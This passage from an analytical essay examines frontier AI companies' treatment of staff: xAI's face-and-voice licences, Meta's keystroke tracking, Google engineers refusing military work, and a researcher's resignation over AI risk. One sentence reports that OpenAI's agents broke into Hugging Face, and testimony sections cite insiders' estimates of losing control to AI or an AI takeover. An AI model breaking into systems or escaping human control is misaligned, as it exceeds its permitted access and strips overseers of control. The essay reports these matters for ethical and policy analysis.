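xAI can argue that producing training data is what a tutor is for, so a recorded conversation is part of the job. That is a fair argument for the recording, but it doesn't stretch to the licence. "Perpetual" means that xAI can go on using a tutor's face after the tutor has left, and "sub-licensable" means that it can let other companies use it too. Someone hired to rate written answers had not taken that on, and might not want to lend their voice to a sexualised character at any price.

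xAI handled a later request differently. In early 2026 it offered employees $420 for their tax returns, which it wanted as training data before the April filing deadline. An offer of payment at least suggests that people may say no. But two months later xAI still hadn't paid, according to Bloomberg News' *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). A joint tax return also contains a spouse's income, which isn't the employee's alone to sell.

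### Keystrokes and clicks at Meta

Meta announced its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to staff in April 2026. Its software recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks on the work computers of US employees, and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted to build AI agents that can do office work, but its models still handled things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a spokesman as saying that the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that models improve by watching skilled people work.

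The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees there was "no option to opt out" of tracking on a company laptop. Meta promised to use the data only to train AI, and specifically not to evaluate anyone's performance.

In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and chat messages that colleagues abroad sent to Americans. Some people working from home said the tool had used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

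Heise's *After protests* reports that some Meta employees repeatedly ignored the consent prompt, others switched the software off in their device settings, and some handed out flyers at several offices. A petition to scrap the programme gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that they were training their own replacements. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs at the time, a tenth of its workforce.

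In June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. People who handled sensitive material or had limited bandwidth could apply for an exemption. Meta also said that it would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

On 22 June, an engineer reported that anyone inside the company could open databases of MCI material. According to Quartz (2026), the exposed data included private conversations and performance-related information, and one employee said it also included personal tax and medical records. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth later said that a researcher had put some of the data in the wrong place.

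Bosworth also gave a scientific reason for easing the rules. He said that a model learns more from varied examples than from many similar ones, and that Meta had been collecting too much of the same thing, so it added an unlimited pause "a couple of weeks" after launch (The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*). This account doesn't fit the June memo, which came about two months after launch and limited each pause to half an hour. But if Bosworth is right about the science, Meta didn't need to record everyone.

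In September the programme was still suspended. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed, but had not explained what it did with the data it already had, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

A lawsuit has cast doubt on Meta's promise about performance. In July, 26 employees alleged that the company had chosen whom to lay off using data that included keystrokes and activity, and that this disadvantaged people who had been on medical or family leave (CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026)). Meta maintains that such decisions are "made by people", according to Tilo's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (2026), but those people may still have used the data. However, MCI had been running for only a few weeks when the layoffs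 began in May, and any keystroke data could have come from other software. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that the judge indicated he wouldn't immediately block most of the layoffs but would look more closely at four workers on visas.

### What agreement proves when refusing may cost the job

Suppose a company asks 100 tutors to sign a release, tells them that the recordings are a job requirement, and all 100 sign. The company has learned that they would rather sign than risk their jobs, but not whether they think the use of their faces is acceptable. If it had asked for volunteers and promised that nobody's manager would see the list, and 60 had signed, their signatures would be some evidence that they found it acceptable, largely because the other 40 had felt able to refuse.

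Staying in the job may count as legal acceptance in California, but it is equally poor evidence that the demand was fair.

People often accept unwelcome conditions for pay. An actor who licenses their face to a film studio has no complaint if the studio then uses it, because the actor knew what the job was before taking it and could negotiate a price. The xAI tutors and Meta engineers, however, already had their jobs when their employers demanded the recordings, and refusing could have cost them a salary they relied on.

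An employee also can't consent for other people. When an engineer in California chats with a colleague in Dublin, the recording contains both sides of the conversation. Even a volunteer at Meta would have handed over messages from people who hadn't agreed to be recorded.

### Privacy law in Illinois, California and Europe

Illinois has the best-known American law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

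The act gives employees less control than this suggests, because it counts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment" as a written release. A company may therefore insist on a signature, provided it discloses what the signature is for. Other parts of the act would cause xAI more trouble. A company must destroy biometric data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. That is hard to reconcile with a perpetual licence. A company also may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent.

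xAI would have two defences. The act has little to say about people recorded outside Illinois, and it doesn't count photographs as biometric identifiers. An ordinary video might fall outside it too, unless xAI extracted measurements of the face or voice.

California's Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since 2023. An employer must tell staff what it collects and why, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions, and the employer may not retaliate against them for asking. But they have no general right to refuse collection. They can sue under the act only after certain data breaches, and otherwise have to rely on regulators to enforce it.

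Meta told employees that it would separate MCI data from their identities, so it couldn't look up or delete any one person's records. If the data is anonymous, the rights to see and delete it under Californian law don't apply. But a chat about someone's performance review or medical treatment can identify that person without naming them. If the reports of what leaked in June are accurate, Meta's claim is doubtful.

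Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if it is freely given. Regulators consider that unlikely at work because employers have more power than employees, who may fear the consequences of refusing. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates those regulators, gives an example of valid consent in its guidelines. A film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming, with no penalty. Britain kept the same basic rule after leaving the EU, so the rule also protects Google DeepMind's staff in London.

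An employer in the EU can rely on another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest, but it has to show that the processing is necessary and that its interest outweighs the effect on staff. It also can't freely reuse data it collected for another purpose. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that feeding an employee's work chats into an AI model is incompatible with the company's original purpose for holding them. Meta told the Irish regulator that data on EU employees was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". That may be true, but the tool would still have recorded messages from EU staff on an American colleague's laptop.

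### Monitoring to stop the theft of model weights

Frontier AI companies also watch their staff to prevent theft, especially of model weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders.

The usual measures include a device check, which confirms that a laptop is encrypted and up to date before it connects, and an access log, which records who opened which files and when. The security team also gets an alert if somebody starts moving an unusually large amount of data.

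Sometimes these measures aren't enough. According to a 2024 US indictment, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential text about AI hardware and software into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. To catch that, a company has to monitor copying and pasting, which is almost as intrusive as what Meta did. But security software can raise an alert when text from a protected file goes somewhere it shouldn't, without storing everything else the person copies.

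| | xAI's recordings | Meta's MCI | Security monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | More lifelike avatars | Agents that can do office work | Preventing theft and misuse of models |
| Does it need everyone? | No | No, on Bosworth's account | Yes, everyone with access |
| What it takes from staff | Face and voice, permanently | Keystrokes, clicks and some screen content | Records of access and file transfers, sometimes clipboard contents |
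| Alternatives | Paid actors | Paid volunteers doing set tasks on separate machines | Giving fewer people access, which still leaves some to monitor |

The second row matters most. A training programme can still collect useful examples if half its participants opt out, but a security system with an opt-out is close to worthless because a thief would opt out. A company can therefore justify compulsory security monitoring on grounds that don't apply to recording staff for a product.

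The people at risk also differ. If Ani's expressions stay a little stiff, xAI loses some customers, but the theft of a model that can help with cyberattacks may harm strangers who had no say in how the company guarded it. Security also serves the company's commercial interests, and better office agents might benefit many people, but Meta could pursue those benefits with volunteers.

Hiring outsiders instead of recording staff isn't necessarily kinder. Platformer notes that data labellers for Meta and other companies already work under similar surveillance and with little job security. They too should know, before they accept the work, what the company will record and how long it will keep the recordings.

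### Where a protective purpose stops

Security justifies only the monitoring it requires. It justifies monitoring a laptop that can access the model weights, but usually not an employee's own phone. Logging file transfers is much easier to justify than recording every private message. The company should delete records once they are too old to help an investigation. It should also tell staff in general terms what it monitors, which it can do without revealing exactly what triggers an alert.

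The justification also ends when the company uses the data for something else. One Meta employee analysed MCI's log files and concluded that the company had attached the tool to its existing data security software. By her account, this gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and clipboard contents, which it stored unencrypted. Colleagues reproduced the analysis, but Meta called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined to address the details. If she was right, Meta was using software that staff had accepted as protection against theft to collect data for a product team, and storing that data unencrypted made it easier to steal.

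Reusing the recordings to find critics can be just as damaging. Suppose an engineer discovers a skipped safety test, opens the test records to make sure, and types an anonymous report on a work laptop. An access log shows who opened the records that week, and a keystroke recorder may hold the text of the report. The company's promise of anonymity then gives little protection unless it keeps reporting channels out of the recordings and bars managers from searching the logs for the person who complained. Security staff may still need those logs to investigate a theft. Someone outside the engineer's chain of command should approve each search and record the reason.

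## Google staff and military work: the right to refuse

xAI and Meta wanted something new from their staff. At Google the dispute is about the ordinary work people already do, and whether they may withhold it when the customer is an army. Staff have protested against military contracts since 2018. At Google DeepMind in London, some of them now want a right of conscientious refusal, which would let them decline assigned work that they believe to be morally wrong. By December 2026 they had not won it.

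### From Project Maven to the deleted pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. When Google's staff learned in early 2018 that the company was helping with it, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it left the project in 2019. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

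A few people went further than signing a letter. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine engineers had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military work, but postponed it after they objected. The engineers had no formal right to refuse, but they had influence and Google could not easily replace them.

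The next big protest went worse for staff. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at two American offices, one of them in the office of the head of Google's cloud business, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days, and more later. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part. The Next Web treats the dismissals as part of a pattern of Google removing employees who object publicly. But an employer can punish staff for occupying an office without punishing them for their opinions, and the episode doesn't show how Google would treat someone who quietly declined an assignment.

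In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its published principles. An engineer who objected to a weapons project could no longer quote the company's own rules to a manager, and had only a personal conviction to cite. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later insisted that the principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to reconcile with the pledge's removal.

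### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

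Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Some also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the limits Anthropic had set, according to The Decoder.

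On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). A week later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation, under a different statute, in a Washington appeals court. In April that court had declined to suspend the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

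In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company refused, so no employee had to. An engineer who opposed autonomous weapons could carry on working, and one who agreed with the Pentagon had no say in the decision. The law also treats refusal by a company differently from refusal by an employee. The US government generally may not punish a company for criticising it, but an employee has no free-speech claim against a private employer.

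A company's refusal also has larger effects. If one engineer steps aside, a colleague usually does the work, but if Anthropic refuses, the military can't use Claude for that purpose at all. One can reasonably object that an elected government should decide how its army fights, not a supplier through its terms of sale. The objection would be stronger if the Pentagon had no other suppliers, but by May it had agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

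### Google's Pentagon deal and the union vote in London

In late April 2026, Google signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that the total had reached about a thousand. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has about 190,000 now, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent in 2018 to about half of 1 per cent.

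That doesn't prove fewer people object. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. One person told Fortune that Google had also made it harder to organise by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven.

Several people resigned. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a Google director's departure in June. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, explained his own departure in July. According to Kanchwala, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions and had used his own time to write a framework of limits for government contracts.

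Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, and began to question her job as she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using a mix of sick leave and holiday (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A right to refuse military work might have given her a simpler option, although by the time she left she objected to much more than one contract.

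Others turned to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose members at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent in May to seek recognition. This would require Google to negotiate with the union on behalf of staff. Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues think. The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

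*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that DeepMind's roughly 1,200 London staff were due to vote soon on union recognition. Management argues that the unions could negotiate only over things like holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts people work on. Management is largely right about what the law can compel. The official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on only those subjects. The unions could therefore win the vote and still have no legal way to make Google discuss a right to refuse military work.

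Google could agree to discuss the right to refuse anyway. DeepMind researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that losing them is a major worry for the company. After Liguori published her employment contract, which bans negative opinions about DeepMind for life, the company began looking at how to amend that clause. Public pressure seems to have prompted this before any union won recognition.

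The campaign also plans "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes over working conditions but not purely political ones. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the television signal for a football final from reaching apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal blocked the action. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first asked for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts. A House of Lords judge later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an industrial one just by rewording it. Still, demanding a personal right to refuse military work looks more like a dispute over working conditions than demanding that Google stop working with the Pentagon does.

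Another union, Prospect, has won permission to recruit in Google's UK offices after a law took effect on 30 October (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect wants a say in how Google introduces AI, but access to the offices doesn't give it one.

### When the order is illegal

An employee who refuses to break the law is in a much better position than one who refuses lawful work on moral grounds, and obeying an illegal order can be worse than losing the job. James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, helped develop software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test, cut its pollution during the test, and let it rise again on the road. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with prosecutors. Although his lawyer said he had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer, a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him in 2017 to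 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000.

If Liang had refused in California and Volkswagen had fired him, he could have relied on *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), a price-fixing case that helped establish California's rule against dismissing people for refusing to commit crimes. Gordon Tameny said the oil company fired him because he wouldn't pressure independent petrol stations to hold down their prices. The Supreme Court of California let him sue in tort as well as for breach of contract, which allowed him to seek larger damages. Section 1102.5 now protects such refusals too.

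The New Jersey case of *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) shows the limits of that protection. Grace Pierce, a doctor, was overseeing research on a diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained a lot of saccharin, a sweetener that some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. Her colleagues eventually agreed to go ahead, but she thought testing it on people would violate the Hippocratic oath. The company took her off the project and she resigned.

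New Jersey's highest court ruled that employers may not dismiss people for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes be a source of that policy. It still ruled against Pierce, because the drug was controversial but not illegal, and human trials couldn't begin until the Food and Drug Administration had considered the plan. The court feared chaos if each researcher could decide by conscience whether a project continued. That worry makes sense if a refusal stops the research, but Pierce could have stepped aside while somebody else ran the trials.

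Most military work at Google resembles Pierce's situation more than Tameny's. The contract permits only lawful uses, so an engineer would need evidence of a particular illegal act before the law on unlawful orders could help. Anthropic's promise to protect people who refuse work that would breach its RSP wouldn't help either, since an engineer can consider a weapons project immoral even if it complies with a safety policy.

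### What religion and belief laws offer

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, employers must make reasonable adjustments for workers' religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Federal guidelines count moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold a traditional faith, but they exclude political opinions. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who wouldn't work on Sundays, the Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse such requests by requiring them to show a burden that is substantial in the context of their whole business. A company with thousands of engineers would struggle to show that moving one of them off military work is such a burden.

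An older case closely resembles Google's situation. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana until it moved him to a department that built turrets for tanks. He asked for other work, but every remaining department made weapons. The foundry wouldn't lay him off, so he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Another Jehovah's Witness at the foundry saw nothing wrong with the turrets, but the Court held that judges shouldn't decide which believer understands the faith correctly. The ruling entitled Thomas to benefits from the state but gave him no right to a job at the foundry.

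Britain's Equality Act protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Under the test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, must concern an important part of human life, and must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. Pacifism should pass this test, but an objection to one contract with one government might count only as an opinion, unless it follows from a wider belief about killing or human rights.

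British employers have no separate duty to accommodate a belief, but if a general rule, such as "everyone accepts the projects we assign", puts people with a particular belief at a disadvantage, the employer must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a London registrar who refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples, lost her case in 2009 because the council was entitled to insist that all registrars serve everyone equally. A DeepMind engineer who declines to work on weapons isn't turning away a member of the public, so Google would need a different justification.

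These laws favour people who can describe their objection as a faith or a settled philosophy. A Quaker who has always opposed war has a stronger claim than a colleague who studied one targeting system carefully and decided it would kill too many civilians, though the colleague may know more about the system.

### Two philosophers on doctors who refuse

Philosophers have argued about conscientious refusal mostly in medicine, where some doctors decline to perform abortions or help patients die. In *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), Mark Wicclair defends a limited right to refuse, which he bases on moral integrity. He argues that people who act against their deepest convictions betray themselves and can do lasting damage to their self-respect. In his view, a doctor may refuse if patients still get information and timely treatment, and if colleagues and the hospital don't carry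 an excessive burden. He also gives more weight to objections that draw on medicine's own values than to purely private ones.

Julian Savulescu would rarely let doctors refuse care on grounds of conscience. He argued in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that people who won't provide legal and beneficial care because it conflicts with their values shouldn't be doctors. Otherwise, he says, a patient's treatment depends on which doctor is on duty. He also argues that if sincerity were enough to justify refusal, a hospital would have to excuse an intensive care doctor who refused to treat anyone over 70 in the belief that such patients had already had a fair share of life. In later work, he and Udo Schuklenk add that nobody is forced to become a doctor, and that a doctor's licence comes with a monopoly over services patients need.

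Savulescu's strongest argument doesn't apply well to Google. A pregnant woman in a small town may have only one doctor, but the Pentagon has several AI suppliers, and Google has many engineers. Engineers also don't hold a licence that shuts out competitors, as doctors do. Some military systems, such as software that detects incoming missiles, protect people, and abandoning one without warning could put lives at risk. That risk is a reason to require engineers to hand over their work properly before they stop, rather than to forbid them from refusing.

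His point about free choice depends on when the person joined. Someone who takes a job on a weapons team has little reason to object that it builds weapons. But people who joined Google between June 2018 and February 2025 did so while the company publicly promised not to build them. Their objection also draws on values the company had adopted, which is the nearest equivalent to Wicclair's preference for medical values.

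### Testing a right to refuse

Suppose a frontier AI company moves the engineer who speeds up training runs to a new team. In four weeks the team will begin adapting a model to recommend targets for armed drones. The work is lawful, and a human will approve every strike. The engineer isn't religious but believes software should have no part in choosing whom to kill.

The company first needs to know whether the objection is sincere. A short written statement to someone outside the engineer's chain of command should normally be enough. That person would assess whether the engineer holds the belief, not whether it is correct. Having refused a similar project before would count in the engineer's favour, and offering to do the work for a bigger bonus would count heavily against the engineer. A recent change of mind shouldn't disqualify anyone, since people often learn what a technology does only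 after working on it.

The engineer and the company owe each other notice. If the engineer hears about the move on Monday and objects by Friday, the company has three weeks to find someone else. If the engineer waits until the night before soldiers start relying on the system, the company can fairly insist on a handover first. The company must also tell staff enough for them to object in time. It may have to keep a classified project's details from anyone without security clearance, but it can usually disclose that the customer is military and whether the system will help select targets.

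Reassignment is the hardest condition to meet, because even if the engineer returns to the training runs at the same pay and grade, those runs produce the general model that the weapons team then adapts. If the right covered everything that contributes to military use, hardly any job at the company would be left, much as Thomas had no department left to move to at the foundry. A workable right would cover projects designed mainly for a military customer, including adapting, testing and maintaining a model for one. An engineer who can't accept improving the general model at all is objecting to the job itself and has to decide whether to resign. If the company has no suitable post within, say, three months, it should offer severance pay and not record the refusal as misconduct.

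The burden on colleagues depends on how many people refuse. On a team of ten with equal workloads, one refusal gives each of the other nine about 11 per cent more work until a replacement arrives. If six refuse, the remaining four would each have two and a half times their usual work, so the company would have to hire more people, or delay or drop the project. Personal exemptions then start to work like a veto, as they did when the nine engineers wouldn't build the air gap.

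A hospital facing mass refusals might have to overrule some because patients can't wait. An AI company can usually recruit people who want to do military work, and it has good reason not to leave targeting software to engineers who hate building it. It should therefore accept the refusals, but not leave the objectors' colleagues to do the extra work indefinitely. In return, it can reasonably ask objectors to take on other unpopular tasks, such as extra night shifts monitoring training runs.

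## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic: is there a duty to warn or to leave?

Most of Google's objectors wanted to decline one kind of work. A right to do so doesn't help someone who objects to the company's main project, since almost every team contributes to it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, came to believe that Anthropic and OpenAI were endangering everyone by racing to build ever more capable AI. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and told the public why. Some colleagues who shared his fears stayed. If those fears are reasonable, it matters whether leaving and speaking out was admirable but optional, or a duty for everyone there who shared them.

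### Seven posts and the replies

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote in seven posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. In his view, many OpenAI staff haven't absorbed what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have, but think they must build advanced AI first because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought American companies might now agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race could require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" but didn't tell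 them to resign.

The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

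Anthropic officially responded that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded much more. On 12 September he published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Amodei ruled out halting training in his essay, while Coxon thought a ban might be necessary. paddo concludes that Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about who should control the technology.

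*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. The endorsements came four days after Coxon's posts, but the timing doesn't prove that he caused them. Pressure had been building since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Critics pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he was there for four months, though some critics said six weeks. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. That is a much weaker charge than "neither company is acting responsibly" suggests. His short stay matters less to his claim about what insiders believe, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed that claim.

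A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks of AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Others noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. He had evidently planned the publicity, as almost anyone who wants a warning to be heard would.

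On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, answered that she didn't know the probability of catastrophe but that 1, 10 and 20 per cent would all be unacceptable.

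### The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

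On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, and the total later reached 1,171. They asked for a slowdown to be made possible later, not for anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and that Amodei signed it himself, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

A junior researcher risks little by signing a statement that the chief executive has signed, so the signature is weak evidence of how worried the researcher is. The statement was still useful, because an employee who suspects that colleagues are worried can now see more than a thousand names on it. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate.

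The government's next step fell well short of the request. In late September, Trump signed an agreement that sets out voluntary steps for the companies and largely lets them police themselves, according to Izaguirre (2026) in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

### Richard De George's test

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for when employees may, or must, warn the public about their employer. He developed it around 1980 and applied it to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, employees may go public if:

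1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. they have reported the danger to their immediate superior;
3. the superior has done nothing effective, and they have exhausted the other internal channels, going as far as the board if necessary.

They must go public if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right;
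5. they have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

Human extinction is serious enough. Even on Hubinger's figure, a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average. The difficulty is the word "will", because nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet in the way Ford could crash a Pinto and watch the fuel leak out. Coxon was making a forecast, and the percentages he, Hubinger and Turner gave are personal estimates. Still, a substantial chance of a disaster this large should be enough to permit employees to speak, because if they had to be certain, they could hardly ever warn about a new danger.

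Coxon does less well on using internal channels. He didn't describe taking his concerns to a manager or the board, either in his posts or in his interview with Mills, and four months is a short time to exhaust those channels. But De George wants employees to report internally so that the company can correct a problem it may not know about or may have underestimated. Anthropic's leaders already knew about this problem. The company's published reporting policy wouldn't have helped either, because it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and deciding to compete with OpenAI isn't a breach.

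Turner came closer to meeting this requirement. According to Stan, Turner told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on the Pentagon contract, and that Google signed the contract before its senior policy staff had finished reading the proposal.

De George asks for all this because an employee who goes public harms the employer and often betrays a confidence. Coxon needed much less justification, because he had already resigned and he published opinions rather than documents. He came closest to betraying a confidence when he reported that executives are more frightened in private, but he named nobody.

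Documented evidence is the requirement that a forecast most clearly fails to meet. Coxon produced no documents, and no document could have proved him right. Hubinger and Marks showed that insiders hold the belief, not that it is true. The requirement makes sense for a faulty fuel tank, because an employee can point to the company's crash tests. But when a danger is unprecedented, there may be no evidence that convinces everybody until the disaster happens.

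A fairer version would be about the present. Dwyer told the council that companies shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. An employee who could document that a company was training a model without such a case would be reporting an existing defect. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is close to this, although he wasn't talking about a particular model in training.

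Coxon also had little reason to expect success. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, but the AI race continued after both. The enormous response Coxon later received can't create a duty in retrospect. So on De George's test, he had no duty to warn the public, and neither did the colleagues who kept quiet.

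### Michael Davis and one's own part in a wrong

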